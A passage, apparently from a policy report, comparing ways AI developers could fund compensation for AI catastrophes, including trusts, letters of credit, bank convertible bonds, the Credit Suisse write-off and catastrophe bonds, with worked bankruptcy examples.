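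Few banks could write such a letter alone. An American national bank generally can't risk more than 15 percent of its capital on one borrower without collateral, so a bank with $100 billion of capital could promise at most $15 billion. Letters of credit also tend to run for a year and renew automatically unless the bank gives notice that it won't renew, which it will want to do as soon as the developer appears to be in financial trouble. The contract should let the trustee draw the full amount and hold it in trust if the bank gives notice and the developer doesn't replace the letter in time.

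A surety bond also puts another company's money behind the promise, but the bond seller usually investigates a claim before paying and can raise many of the developer's defences. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, explains that a regulator may let a mine's bond seller do the clean-up instead of paying. That option is of little use when the harm is 1,000 deaths. GAO also reports that regulators sometimes found it hard to tell whether bond sellers were financially sound. A seller might refuse to cover an AI catastrophe at the prices Boyd found for environmental bonds, or might demand collateral for the whole sum.

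The Decoder reports that OpenAI is considering self-insurance, which could take the form of a captive, an insurer that the developer owns. The developer pays premiums to the captive, which invests them and pays claims. The captive brings in outside money only if it buys reinsurance. A captive that started empty and collected $1 billion a year would need about 20 years to build up $20 billion, ignoring interest and claims. Some captives lend their money back to their owners, so their main asset becomes a loan to the company whose failure they are supposed to cover.

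A bare guarantee is a promise to pay with no assets set aside. It costs the developer nothing, and it can be valuable when a rich parent company guarantees the liabilities of a poor subsidiary, because victims can then claim against the parent. A developer that guarantees only its own liabilities may make a claim easier to prove, but it adds no money to pay it.

### Following one claim through bankruptcy

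The developer in the first example has $50 billion and owes $200 billion to victims and $150 billion to suppliers. The $20 billion pledge comes out of the $50 billion, except where a bank or bond seller pays with its own money. The table excludes legal costs and assumes no other lender holds collateral.

| Form of the $20 billion pledge | Victims receive | Suppliers receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare guarantee | $28.6 billion | $21.4 billion |
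| Irrevocable trust | $36.4 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Letter of credit or surety bond, fully backed by the developer's cash | $36.4 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Letter of credit or surety bond, with no collateral | $45.7–48.6 billion | $21.4 billion |
| Captive that holds government securities | $36.4 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Captive that lent its money back to the developer | $29.7 billion | $20.3 billion |

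With a trust, the victims get the $20 billion set aside and still have $180 billion of unpaid claims. They share the other $30 billion with the suppliers and get $16.4 billion of it.

A bank that demands $20 billion in cash collateral does no more for victims than a trust, since the developer's cash ends up paying them either way. A bank without collateral adds its own money and then becomes a creditor of the developer. The victims' exact total depends on whether the court ranks the bank's claim level with theirs or behind it. The bank stands to lose more than $17 billion, so it would look hard at the developer before signing. (Securing the pledge may also require the consent of existing lenders, because loan agreements often forbid a borrower from tying up its assets for someone else.)

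When the developer files for bankruptcy in the United States, an automatic stay freezes lawsuits against it and efforts to collect from its property. The stay normally doesn't prevent a bank from paying on a letter of credit or a bond seller from paying on a bond, because neither is using the developer's property. It shouldn't stop a properly drafted trust from paying either, though creditors may ask the court to hold the money while they argue that the developer still owns it. Money in a captive insurer is less protected, because the court may treat the insurance policy as the developer's property, and whoever takes charge of the bankrupt developer also controls the captive's shares.

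The stay can block payment indirectly, by halting the lawsuit, if a trust pays only after a final judgment against the developer. The panel that decides whether the trigger has occurred should therefore be able to do so without a lawsuit or the developer's signature. BP's agreement was weak on this point because, for claims settled in court, BP's own representatives had to send the payment instructions. If the BP subsidiary that set up the trust had gone bankrupt, the trustees would have had to ask the bankruptcy court for another way to process those claims.

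Courts can also reverse payments a company made shortly before it failed. If an insolvent developer pays an existing debt in the 90 days before filing for bankruptcy, and the creditor gets more than it would have in a liquidation, the court can generally take the money back as a "preference". The period is a year if the creditor is an insider. Separate rules on fraudulent transfers cover assets a company moved to keep them from its creditors, or gave up for less than fair value while insolvent. These rules reach back two years under federal law and usually four under state law.

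Suppose a solvent developer puts $10 billion in trust in 2027. Its model causes a disaster on 1 March 2030, and the developer adds another $10 billion on 1 April, then files for bankruptcy on 1 June. The second payment favours victims who were already creditors in April, so the developer's suppliers could try to recover it and share it among all the creditors. They would have a much weaker case against the first payment, because in 2027 the developer could pay its debts and had no victims to favour. Giving a bank last-minute collateral for a letter of credit could be challenged in the same way.

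### When coal companies guaranteed themselves

American law requires coal companies to restore the land they mine and to provide financial backing in case they don't. It also lets states accept a "self-bond", which is an unsecured guarantee from the mining company. GAO reviewed the federal rules for coal, hardrock mining, onshore oil and gas, wind and solar power, and found that only coal companies could self-bond.

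To qualify for self-bonding, a company needed a history of solvency and continuous operation. It also needed a credit rating of A or better, a net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds could not exceed 25 percent of its tangible net worth in the country.

Despite those tests, three of the biggest companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. Mining Technology reports that bankrupt companies then accounted for about half of American coal production. Peabody had self-bonded nearly $1.4 billion of clean-up costs, according to HeraldNet's *Coal bankruptcies may leave taxpayers paying for clean up*. About $800 million of this was in Wyoming, where Arch and Alpha together had another $900 million of clean-up to do, according to The Nation's *Big Coal Is Bankrupt. Who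 Will Pay to Clean Up Its Mess?* In total, the three bankrupt companies were responsible for at least $2.3 billion of clean-up.

The amount at risk is larger than the amount taxpayers lost, because a bankrupt mining company can keep operating and still do the clean-up. But Alpha and Arch tried to shed their clean-up obligations in bankruptcy court, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Says Coal Mine Companies Should Cover Full Cleanup* (2016). Sally Jewell, then Interior Secretary, said the companies remained responsible for the work they had agreed to do. She had little else to enforce, because the guarantee was backed only by the companies' own finances.

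Regulators had trouble replacing self-bonds once a company no longer qualified for them. A bond seller that would have covered a healthy company cheaply may want full collateral from a failing one, and a regulator that insists on a replacement bond could push the company into bankruptcy. Officials told GAO that it was similarly difficult to get extra clean-up money from struggling companies.

In August 2016 the federal mining regulator advised states to check whether companies with self-bonds still qualified, and not to accept new ones. A month later it said it planned to consider changing its regulations. When GAO published its report in March 2018, the law still let states decide whether to accept self-bonds. GAO recommended that Congress abolish self-bonding, and the Interior Department neither agreed nor disagreed. Eight states still held about $1.2 billion of self-bonds in 2017, including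 $426 million in Wyoming. This was less than Peabody alone had once guaranteed. Surety bonds made up 76 percent of the $10.2 billion that regulators held for coal mines.

Other kinds of backing failed less completely. Coal companies forfeited more than 450 bonds and other assurances between July 2007 and June 2016. In cases that did not rely on shared bond pools, the money covered the clean-up 52 percent of the time and fell short 22 percent of the time. Regulators had not yet determined whether it was enough in the rest. The money therefore fell short in about three in ten of the cases where the outcome was known, even though engineers could estimate the cost of the work in advance.

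A frontier developer could easily pass the coal companies' tests. One with $80 billion of tangible net worth in the United States could guarantee $20 billion, but a catastrophe might wipe out that net worth in the same week it created the claims. Developers could also fail together, as the coal companies did, if demand for AI collapsed or governments took several companies' models offline after one disaster.

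### Proof before a ship can sail

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the law behind the shipowners' premiums that Boyd studied, requires ship operators to prove they can pay for a spill before one happens. The U.S. Coast Guard's *About Vessel Certification* explains that operators must obtain a Certificate of Financial Responsibility by showing they can cover clean-up and damage up to the law's liability limits. With a few exceptions, the rule applies to vessels over 300 gross tons in American waters and to vessels of any size that transfer oil between ships in the U.S. exclusive economic zone. Since January 2022, it has also applied to all tank vessels over 100 gross tons, under the Coast Guard's *Financial Responsibility—Vessels; Superseded Pollution Funds*.

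An operator can prove its ability to pay with insurance or a surety bond, among other methods. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) allowed no more than four insurers to sign an insurance guarantee and no more than ten companies to sign a surety bond. These limits spare claimants from having to pursue dozens of small guarantors. Under the same limits, a $20 billion AI pledge would require an average of at least $5 billion from each insurer or $2 billion from each bond seller. Both amounts are far more than the AI coverage that insurers now sell.

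The Coast Guard can enforce the rule because ships have to enter ports. It can detain a ship without a certificate or refuse it entry, and the operator may face daily fines or lose the ship. A separate law on hazardous substances, *42 USC 9608*, lets claimants sue a ship's guarantor directly, which helps when the shipowner is bankrupt or hard to find. An AI pledge could copy this by giving the victims' trustee a direct claim against every bank, insurer or bond seller that backs the pledge.

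The certificate proves only that someone can pay up to the legal limit, which depends on the ship's tonnage. Tonnage is at least somewhat related to how much oil a ship can spill. The limit for an AI developer's certificate would have to come from one of the less reliable methods in the previous section.

### BP's trust came after the spill

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010. JURIST's *BP, DOJ complete negotiations on $20 billion oil spill victim fund* (2010) reports that BP and the Justice Department negotiated the terms of a compensation fund. BP deposited the first $3 billion on 9 August, 111 days after the explosion. Insurance Journal (2010) quotes Bob Dudley, who led BP's Gulf restoration work, as saying the fund was meant to assure people that BP would stand behind its commitment.

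The agreement required another $2 billion by the end of 2010 and $1.25 billion in each of the next 12 quarters. For most of that time, victims depended on BP's ability to keep paying. The agreement reduced their risk with collateral worth at least as much as the unpaid instalments. If BP's subsidiary missed an instalment and didn't pay within ten business days, the trustees could demand the entire unpaid balance and seize the collateral.

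In October 2010, BP (2010) announced that the collateral would be a royalty on production from several of its oil and gas fields in the Gulf. Petroleum News' *BP may use drilling money as collateral* had reported criticism that relying on drilling revenue would encourage the government to let BP keep drilling offshore. The same objection would apply to an AI developer that pledged revenue from its models, because victims' compensation would depend on keeping the models in use. A government order to shut them down would make the collateral worthless.

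BP finished its payments to the trust in 2012, about a year early. It had said it would cut capital spending, sell $10 billion of assets and drop its dividend. By the end of 2012, its total charge for the spill had reached $42.2 billion, according to Offshore Energy's *UK*. That charge included a criminal settlement, which the trust could not pay because its terms excluded fines and penalties. BP also remained liable for valid claims that the trust couldn't cover.

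BP could fill a trust after the disaster because it had other oil fields and saleable assets. An AI developer with one main product might have neither. A developer near insolvency would also be subject to the preference rules, since each deposit would pay existing creditors. And the trust could not have given BP any extra reason to prevent the April 2010 explosion, because nobody had promised it beforehand. The BP trust is therefore good evidence that a large company can pay $20 billion under political pressure, but it gives little reason to think that an AI developer can wait until after a disaster to set money aside.

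### Running the fund

The terms of BP's trust are a more useful model for an AI developer than its timing. The agreement barred BP's employees and affiliates from serving as trustees. BP appointed the first two individual trustees, a former federal judge and Kent Syverud, but had no power to remove them. They could remove each other only for incapacity, failure in their duties, or serious misconduct such as dishonesty or gross negligence. The remaining trustee would then choose a replacement, or a Delaware court would if none remained. These terms prevent a company from waiting until a disaster to install friendlier trustees.

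The trustees followed payment orders and did not decide who deserved compensation. The orders came from Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the claims facility, or, for court judgments, settlements and government costs, from BP's own representatives. An AI trust would do better to take all its orders from the panel that decides whether the trigger has occurred.

BP's trustees could put the money only in highly rated government money-market funds, short-term Treasury bills and deposits at strong banks, with no more than $1 billion in any one fund and $200 million in any one bank. Returns were bound to be modest, but the cash would be available when needed. An AI fund should have similar limits, because shares in the developer, its suppliers or other technology companies might lose most of their value in the disaster that triggers the payment.

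The contract must also provide for top-ups, because the panel may raise the amount or a payout may reduce the balance. In Utah, a regulator reviewed a mine in 2014 and asked for about $195,000 on top of the $445,000 it already held. The company had filed for bankruptcy the year before and never paid the extra amount, though officials still expected the original sum to be enough. An AI developer's contract could require the developer to add money earlier, for example when its cash fell below twice the payments due in the next year. By the time the developer missed a payment, it might have nothing left to add. A letter of credit for future increases would also help, as long as the bank issued it while the developer was financially healthy.

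### When the developer gets its money back

Coal companies get their bonds back only after they show that the plants they put back on a closed mine have grown successfully for five years. The period is ten years in places with 26 inches of rain or less a year, because the ground there takes longer to recover.

An AI contract should likewise start the claims period only when the model is no longer in use. Cloud companies may still run a model for customers, and agents built on it may still be working, after the developer removes it from its own website. The developer should have to show that these copies are gone. The trustee could then hold the money for the claims period, such as the six years suggested earlier, or longer if the panel is still investigating an incident.

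BP's trust was due to end on 30 April 2016, but the trustees could extend it by six months at a time while they expected at least $1 billion of further claims. During an extension, the trust could keep 110 percent of the expected claims and return the rest to BP. Under the same rule, if the trustees of a $20 billion AI trust expected $6 billion of further claims, the trust would keep $6.6 billion and return $13.4 billion. The BP trust also couldn't end on schedule while the subsidiary was bankrupt, a protection worth copying.

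To get the surplus, BP's subsidiary had to promise to return it if the trustees had underestimated the claims, but the agreement didn't require collateral for that promise. An AI developer that wanted an early refund could back its promise with a letter of credit for the same amount, at least until the claims period ended.

Deciding when to release the money is harder if the model's weights have been published, because the developer can never show that every copy is gone, and the danger may outlast a fixed period such as the ARCH Act's five years. A model that helps attackers exploit known software flaws becomes less useful to them as people fix those flaws, but one that helps them make a dangerous virus could stay just as useful until someone develops a vaccine or better detection. Whether the weights were published or stolen, the panel should test the old model against current defences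 before releasing any money.

A developer that frequently releases models would soon have a lot of money locked up. If it published one model a year and had to hold $20 billion in trust for each one for five years, the total would reach $100 billion by the fifth year. It could use a single $20 billion fund for all five models, but a disaster involving one might then leave nothing for victims of the others. A compromise would be to size the fund for the most dangerous model still in circulation and require the developer to refill it after any payout. The developer would have to do so just after a disaster, so it should arrange a letter of credit for the refill before publishing the weights.

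## Shares, debt and pay that convert after a harm

Keeping $20 billion in a trust could cost a developer $1.6 billion a year in lost returns. The developer could avoid most of that cost by promising something other than cash. Its lenders could agree to give up their bonds after a disaster, or the company could promise new shares to a victims' trust. Founders could pledge their own shares, and executives could agree to lose pay they have earned but not yet received.

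Banks and insurers already use some of these arrangements. How they might work for AI developers is an inference from that experience, which mostly involves companies rebuilding their own finances rather than compensating outsiders.

| Commitment | Who loses | Who gains | When victims can spend the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debt written off | Lenders | Shareholders and other creditors, unless the terms name the victims | As interest and repayments would have fallen due, if the terms redirect them |
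| Debt that becomes shares | Lenders and existing shareholders, in proportions set by the conversion price | Other creditors, who face less competition for cash | Only if the terms give the savings or the shares to victims |
| New shares for a victims' trust | Existing shareholders | Victims | When the trust sells the shares |
| Founders' pledged shares | Founders | Victims | When the trust sells the shares |
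| Right to sell shares at a fixed price | The investor who must buy them, and existing shareholders | The developer, unless the terms name the victims | When the investor pays |
| Deferred pay | Executives | The developer, unless the terms name the victims | When the pay would have fallen due |

### How a bank's convertible bonds work

A contingent convertible bond, or CoCo, turns into shares or loses its value when the bank that issued it gets into financial trouble. Banks began selling CoCos in 2009, after governments rescued several large banks with public money.

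*CoCos* (Avdjiev, Kartasheva and Bogdanova, 2013) explains the design choices for contingent convertible bonds. A mechanical trigger usually compares the bank's core capital, which is mainly shareholders' money, with its risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has $60 billion of core capital and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 6 percent. A $10 billion loss would cut the ratio to about 5 percent. International rules require a trigger of at least 5.125 percent for these bonds to count as Additional Tier 1 (AT1) capital, so any AT1 bonds would convert. Converting $20 billion of them would raise the ratio to about 7 percent and reduce the bank's debt, but it would not bring in any cash.

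A conversion trigger based on accounting ratios can react too late. Citibank's regulatory ratios stayed comfortably above the requirements even when its stock market value was only 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets. A trigger based on the share price would react faster, but bondholders might bet against the shares to push the price down and force a conversion. Regulators can also be allowed to trigger conversion when they think a bank is about to fail, but investors then have to guess when they will act. Chen, Wang and Xia had to include this discretion in their pricing model, alongside the capital ratio and the share price (*When ratios fall*, 2026).

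An AI bond would need a trigger based on harm. One advantage over a trigger based on a capital ratio is that the debt could convert while the developer was still solvent and its shares were worth something.

The conversion price determines how lenders and shareholders split the loss. Suppose a developer with a billion shares borrows $20 billion when its shares trade at $200, and the price falls to $80 after a disaster. The table excludes the effect of the conversion itself on the share price.

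| What happens to the $20 billion of debt | New shares for lenders | Value at $80 a share | Old shareholders' part of the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written off | None | Nothing | 100% |
| Converts at the original $200 | 100 million | $8 billion | 90.9% |
| Converts at the market price, but at no less than $100 | 200 million | $16 billion | 83.3% |
| Converts at the market price of $80 | 250 million | $20 billion | 80% |

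Converting the debt at the market share price protects lenders but can leave existing shareholders with almost nothing. At $1 a share, the lenders would get 20 billion shares and own 95 percent of the company. Avdjiev and colleagues point out that this threat gives shareholders more reason to avoid the trigger than a price fixed in advance would. Setting a minimum conversion price is a compromise between the two.

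### Whether the bonds make banks more careful

Shareholders can profit when a bond converts if the lenders lose more than the shareholders do. Tobias Berg and Christoph Kaserer call this "convert to steal", and Kaserer thinks banks shouldn't be able to count such bonds as capital, according to *When shareholders exacerbate their own banks' crisis* (2014).

Theorists disagree about how much this matters. Chan and van Wijnbergen (2016), in *CoCo Design, Risk Shifting Incentives and Financial Fragility*, conclude that bonds always encourage risk-taking if they are written off or give lenders too few shares. But Martynova and Perotti (2018), in *Convertible Bonds and Bank Risk-Taking*, argue that write-offs are the best design for preventing risk. When a bank sheds debt, its owners have more to lose from its next gamble, and diluting them weakens this effect. The two papers seem to disagree about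 whether the owners' gain from reaching the trigger outweighs their better incentives afterwards.

For an AI catastrophe, the incentive before the trigger matters much more than the incentive after it, because the victims gain little from a developer that becomes careful afterwards. A bank, by contrast, may survive several bad years and behave better after each.

The evidence from banks is mixed too. *CoCo issuance and bank fragility* (2017) covers 731 bonds worth $521 billion and finds that issuing them lowered the cost of insuring a bank's other debt against default. The effect was strongest for bonds that converted into shares or had mechanical triggers, and bonds with only discretionary triggers had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the bank's other lenders felt safer, but they would feel safer whenever someone else absorbed losses before them, even if the bank took more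 risks.

Fatouh, Neamţu and van Wijnbergen (2021), in *Risk-taking and uncertainty*, found that issuing CoCo bonds increased banks' risk-taking. Bank Underground's *CoCo bonds and the risk appetite of banks* (2022) reports that all 46 bonds issued in the UK could give shareholders a gain when triggered, and that banks took more risk where the expected gain was larger. Almost all its tests suggested that banks already prone to risk-taking were no more likely to issue the bonds, which makes it more plausible that the bonds caused the extra risk-taking.

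An AI developer should therefore avoid debt that is simply written off after a disaster. In the earlier example, a precaution cut the yearly risk of disaster by half a percentage point. If a disaster also erased $20 billion of debt for a developer that survived it, the precaution would be worth $100 million a year less to shareholders.

### The Credit Suisse write-off

On 19 March 2023, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over its failing rival Credit Suisse. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. The bondholders got nothing, while UBS agreed to pay $3.23 billion for the bank, according to WealthBriefingAsia's *FINMA Itemises Credit Suisse's Bond Write-Down* (2023). In an ordinary bankruptcy, shareholders get nothing until lenders have been repaid in full.

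FINMA (2023) gave two justifications. The bond contracts provided for a write-off in a "viability event", such as extraordinary government support, and the government had just guaranteed emergency loans to the bank. An emergency ordinance also authorised FINMA to order the write-off.

About 3,000 investors appealed against FINMA's order, and on 1 October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court revoked it in the first of about 360 cases (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The court found that no viability event had occurred, because Credit Suisse still had enough capital and the government had only helped it get enough cash to meet withdrawals. It also found that the order had no valid legal basis and considered the ordinance unconstitutional, but it did not decide whether the bondholders should get their bonds back.

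Bahar (2025), in *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law*, thinks the court separated cash from capital too sharply. Depositors were leaving Credit Suisse because they had lost confidence in it, and that would eventually have destroyed its capital too. Together, the write-off and a government guarantee of 9 billion francs gave UBS a cushion of about 25 billion francs against losses. Bahar argues that without the write-off, either the merger would have failed or the government would have had to guarantee more. But Credit Suisse itself said in an email on the day of the write-off that the terms did not allow it.

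FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, which suspended the lower court's ruling. The bonds therefore remain worthless until the final judgment, according to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*. In March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to let three investors see confidential exchanges between FINMA and UBS, as Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026) reports. In July an American appeals court rejected a separate claim for about $370 million, ruling that Switzerland has sovereign immunity, according to Bluewin's *U.S. Court of Appeals Dismisses AT1 Lawsuit Against Switzerland*.

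The main appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026 (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026). By then, the Supreme Court had upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue when it dismissed a claim against the state (Feller and Frey, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, 2026). The ruling helps FINMA, but it doesn't settle whether the bonds' own trigger had occurred. Even if the investors win, they may not recover the full 16.5 billion francs. Bahar notes that the bonds were trading at around 30 percent of face value before the rescue, which would make them worth about 5 billion.

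Bondholders in India have won a similar case. In March 2020, an official running the failing Yes Bank wrote off 84.15 billion rupees of AT1 bonds one day after the government published a rescue plan. A draft of the plan had included the write-off, but the final version left it out. On 15 October 2026, India's Supreme Court held that the official had no authority to order the write-off, according to Mansukhlal Hiralal & Company's *Supreme Court Holds Yes Bank Administrator Lacked Authority To Write Off* (2026).

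An AI contract can avoid the Yes Bank problem by naming who may declare the trigger and by when. A dispute like the one over Credit Suisse is harder to prevent, because governments improvise in a crisis. Making the conversion depend only on the harm would help, since neither a rescue nor the developer's financial health could then affect whether the conversion was valid.

### Giving the debt to victims instead of cancelling it

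Suppose the bankrupt developer from the earlier examples, with $50 billion to pay $350 billion of claims, also owes lenders $20 billion on bonds. The victims then receive $27.0 billion, or $28.6 billion, as before, if the contract cancels the bonds. Cancelling $20 billion of debt gives them only about $1.5 billion more, and the suppliers get most of the remaining benefit.

The victims would receive more if the contract transferred the bonds to their trust. They would still receive their $27.0 billion, and the trust would also collect the $2.7 billion that the lenders would have received, for a total of $29.7 billion.

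A solvent developer saves more when its debt is cancelled, but the savings come slowly. AT1 bonds have no repayment date, so cancelling $20 billion of similar bonds that paid 8 percent interest would save the developer $1.6 billion a year, all of which it could spend on computing. If the victims' trust owned the bonds instead, it could collect the interest or sell the bonds to raise cash sooner, though buyers would pay less for them after a disaster.

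Transferring the bonds also avoids rewarding the shareholders, because the developer still owes the money. The lenders bear the loss, so they would charge extra interest in advance. If they thought the yearly chance of a disaster was 1 percent, they would want at least $200 million more a year. Once the rate is fixed, though, the developer could take more risk at the lenders' expense. Bonds that last only two or three years would let lenders raise the rate for a careless developer, but the developer might be unable to sell new ones when it was in trouble.

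The choice of lenders matters too. *Contingent Capital with Stock Price Triggers in Interbank Networks* (2020) shows how one bank's conversion can trigger conversions at other banks when they hold each other's bonds. A cloud company that lends to an AI developer, owns shares in it and rents computers to it could lose on all three at once.

### Shares are worth least when victims need them

Suppose a developer's founders pledge 100 million shares, worth $200 each, to a trust for victims of a disaster. The pledge is worth $20 billion when it is made. If the share price falls by 60 percent after a disaster, the trust gets shares worth $8 billion. If the developer becomes insolvent, the trust gets nothing of value, because shareholders rank behind every creditor.

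The founders could allow for the fall by pledging more shares. They would have to pledge $50 billion of shares to have $20 billion left after a 60 percent fall, or $200 billion to have the same amount left after a 90 percent fall.

A company can instead promise the trust new shares worth a fixed amount. For example, a developer with a billion shares might promise $20 billion worth. If the developer is worth $80 billion after the disaster, the trust needs a quarter of the company, so the developer must issue 333 million new shares. If it is worth $40 billion, the trust needs half, so the developer must issue a billion new shares. If it is worth $20 billion or less, no number of new shares is enough.

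This problem is much smaller for a company as valuable as Anthropic. A 60 percent fall from around $1.5 trillion would leave $600 billion, and the trust would need only 3.3 percent of the company to hold $20 billion. But a company worth $600 billion could probably pay a $20 billion court award without the trust. Shares help victims most when the developer survives and the victims have no enforceable claim, perhaps because a court found that the developer had taken reasonable care. Victims should receive the shares in addition to any damages, since exchanging a claim for shares would put them behind suppliers in the order of repayment.

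The trust can't pay hospital bills with shares, so it has to sell them. Suppose that after the crash, investors trade $1 billion of the shares each day, and the trust can sell a tenth of that without pushing the price down further. Selling $8 billion would take 80 trading days, or about four months. The trust could wait for a better price, but the victims' compensation would then depend on the success of the company that harmed them, and they might want its dangerous model to stay on sale.

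The developer should authorise the new shares when it signs the contract, because its shareholders might refuse to approve them after a disaster. If the developer went bankrupt before issuing them, a court might rank the trust's claim with the shareholders' claims.

A pledge of shares also adds less deterrence than its starting value suggests. If the shares fall 60 percent, the founders lose $12 billion of their $20 billion whether or not they made the pledge, so the pledge costs them only the remaining $8 billion, and nothing extra if the company is insolvent. Cash that founders have already taken out of the company, such as the roughly $2 billion Anthropic's founders raised in the November offering, would be better backing because it keeps its value in a crash and the company's creditors usually can't reach it.

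### Selling shares at a price fixed beforehand

A catastrophe equity put protects an insurer against a fall in its share price after a disaster. The insurer pays an investor a regular fee for the right to sell the investor new shares at a set price if disaster losses exceed a stated amount. If a hurricane causes such losses, the insurer can raise capital at that price even if its shares have fallen.

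An AI developer could pay an investor for the right to sell it 100 million new shares at $200 each after a disaster. If the share price had fallen to $80, the investor would pay $20 billion for shares worth about $8 billion and lose about $12 billion. If the chance of such a disaster were 1 percent a year, the investor would expect to lose $120 million a year, or $200 million if the disaster made the shares worthless. The investor would charge more than that because nobody knows the odds, but the fee might still be much less than the yearly cost of keeping $20 billion in reserve.

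The put brings in new money, but the investor normally pays it to the developer, which could spend it on keeping its data centres running. The contract should require the investor to pay the victims' trust directly. The developer's existing shareholders would then also bear part of the cost, because the developer would issue shares without receiving cash for them.

An investor's promise to buy shares can fail in the worst disasters. Investors often insist on a clause that lets them refuse to buy if the insurer's net worth has fallen too far. American bankruptcy law also generally prevents a bankrupt company from forcing investors to buy its shares under an earlier contract. The trust should therefore be able to demand the money as soon as a panel confirms the trigger, before the developer files for bankruptcy. It also needs collateral from the investor, who might otherwise default.

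Investors would have more reason to worry about an AI developer than about an insurer. Insurers can often charge higher premiums after a hurricane, so their shares may recover, while a developer might lose its customers or its permission to operate. Avdjiev and colleagues note that natural disasters happen independently of the business cycle, which makes investments tied to them useful for spreading risk. But an AI catastrophe could bring down technology shares generally, so an investor with many of them would lose on both the put and the rest of its portfolio.

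### Pay that executives lose

Deferred pay can expose a developer's executives to financial loss from a disaster even when its shareholders are well protected. Suppose an executive would lose $50 million if a disaster happened. The $1 billion precaution from the earlier example would reduce the executive's expected loss by $250,000 a year, at the company's expense. An executive with shares in the company would weigh this against the precaution's effect on profits.

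Deferred pay is small compared with the cost of a catastrophe. If 200 senior employees each had $10 million of it, the total would be $2 billion. If the developer had promised it in shares, a 60 percent fall in the share price would reduce that to $800 million. Cancelling the pay helps victims only if the developer has to give the money to a trust for them, and an insolvent developer may not have the cash.

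During the Credit Suisse rescue, the Swiss finance ministry cancelled bonuses for the executive board and cut them by 50 and 25 percent for the next two levels of management. A lower court ruled against the cuts, but the Supreme Court upheld them in a final ruling dated 16 September 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*. It rejected delaying the bonuses instead, because the bankers would still benefit indirectly from state aid. The ruling doesn't cover bonuses the bank paid before the rescue, so an AI developer that wants pay to stay at risk for years has to withhold it for that long.

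Credit Suisse had also paid some bankers in certificates modelled on its AT1 bonds, and the write-off covered these. Bloomberg's *UBS Defeats Ex-Credit Suisse Managing Directors' Back-Pay Claims* reports that arbitrators disagreed about whether the trigger had occurred. One rejected claims from two former managing directors, interpreting "capital adequacy" to include a bank's ability to keep operating under stress. They had left the bank in 2019 and 2021, well before it collapsed. Another arbitrator awarded a former head of currency trading nearly $1 million, and UBS is trying to overturn that award.

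Applying forfeiture to former employees makes sense for AI, because a model may cause harm years after the people who approved its release have left. But an engineer who had no say in the release shouldn't lose pay because of it. Forfeiture also gives everyone it covers a reason to hide evidence. A contract could let employees keep all their deferred pay if they reported the danger before the disaster, or part of it if they promptly reported what they knew afterwards.

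## Selling the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds

An investor who agrees to buy a developer's shares if a disaster happens might default. A catastrophe bond removes this danger by collecting the investors' money in advance. If the disaster happens, they lose some or all of it.

### Where the money goes

Suppose a developer wants $20 billion of cover for three years. It sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, solely for this deal. Investors buy $20 billion of bonds from the company, which puts the money into safe assets such as short-term government debt. Each year the developer pays a coupon, which works like an insurance premium, and the company passes it on to the investors along with what the assets earn. If the coupon is 10 percent and the assets earn 4 percent, the investors receive $2.8 billion a year, $2 billion of it from the developer.

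If the trigger occurs within the three years, the company pays out the $20 billion, and the investors have no claim against the developer for their loss. Otherwise the company repays them at the end. For AI, the contract should let the company hold the money past the three years while a panel decides whether an event that occurred within them qualifies.

The collateral doesn't belong to the developer, so other creditors can't reach it in a bankruptcy. In the example of a developer with $50 billion to pay $350 billion of claims, the victims receive $36.4 billion if the developer has put $20 billion of its own cash in trust. With a $20 billion catastrophe bond instead, they receive $47.3 billion, because the investors' money is added to the developer's.

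This works only if the contract pays the victims directly. Most catastrophe bonds pay the insurer that sponsored them, which uses the money to pay claims. If a bankrupt developer received the $20 billion, its suppliers would take a share and the victims would end up with $40 billion.

A bond can cost more than a trust. Locking up $20 billion of its own cash in a trust would cost the developer $1.6 billion a year in lost returns, at the eight-point gap used earlier. A 2 percent yearly chance of forfeiting the money would add $400 million in expected losses. The total, $2 billion, equals a 10 percent coupon on a bond of the same size. With a 14 percent coupon, the bond would cost $800 million a year more than the trust. Bonds therefore make most sense for developers that don't have the cash or could earn unusually high returns on it.

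### What investors charge for cyber attacks

The closest precedent is the market for cyber catastrophe bonds, which protect insurers against attacks or failures that hit many customers at once. The main part of this market grew from $785 million at the end of 2024 to $1.235 billion a year later, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best reported by the catastrophe bond news service Artemis.

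The insurer Beazley issued the largest cyber bond at the time, raising $300 million in three layers. The Royal Gazette reports that investors receive 7 percent a year on the safest $140 million, 9 percent on the next $100 million and 10.5 percent on the riskiest $60 million, all on top of what the collateral earns. The riskiest layer starts to cover Beazley's losses when they reach $500 million. Artemis puts the yearly chance of this at 2.33 percent and the expected loss at 2.05 percent of the principal. The expected loss is lower because some disasters would use up only part of the layer.

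Investors in the riskiest layer therefore receive about five times their expected loss. They used to demand more for cyber risk. Artemis calculates that Beazley's 2024 bonds paid an average of 10.71 times the expected loss, compared with 6.84 times for the new bond. Insurers call the extra return an "innovation premium", which has shrunk as investors have become familiar with cyber risk.

Cyber bonds are an imperfect guide to the price of AI bonds. Beazley can estimate expected losses for investors because it has claims records and the industry has models of cyber disasters. But the insurance economist Martin Eling points out, in a study described in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, that AI can also do harm when nobody has attacked the system, for example through a wrong prediction or weak oversight. A model of hacking won't include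 those losses.

### A bond for each developer, priced by a safety index

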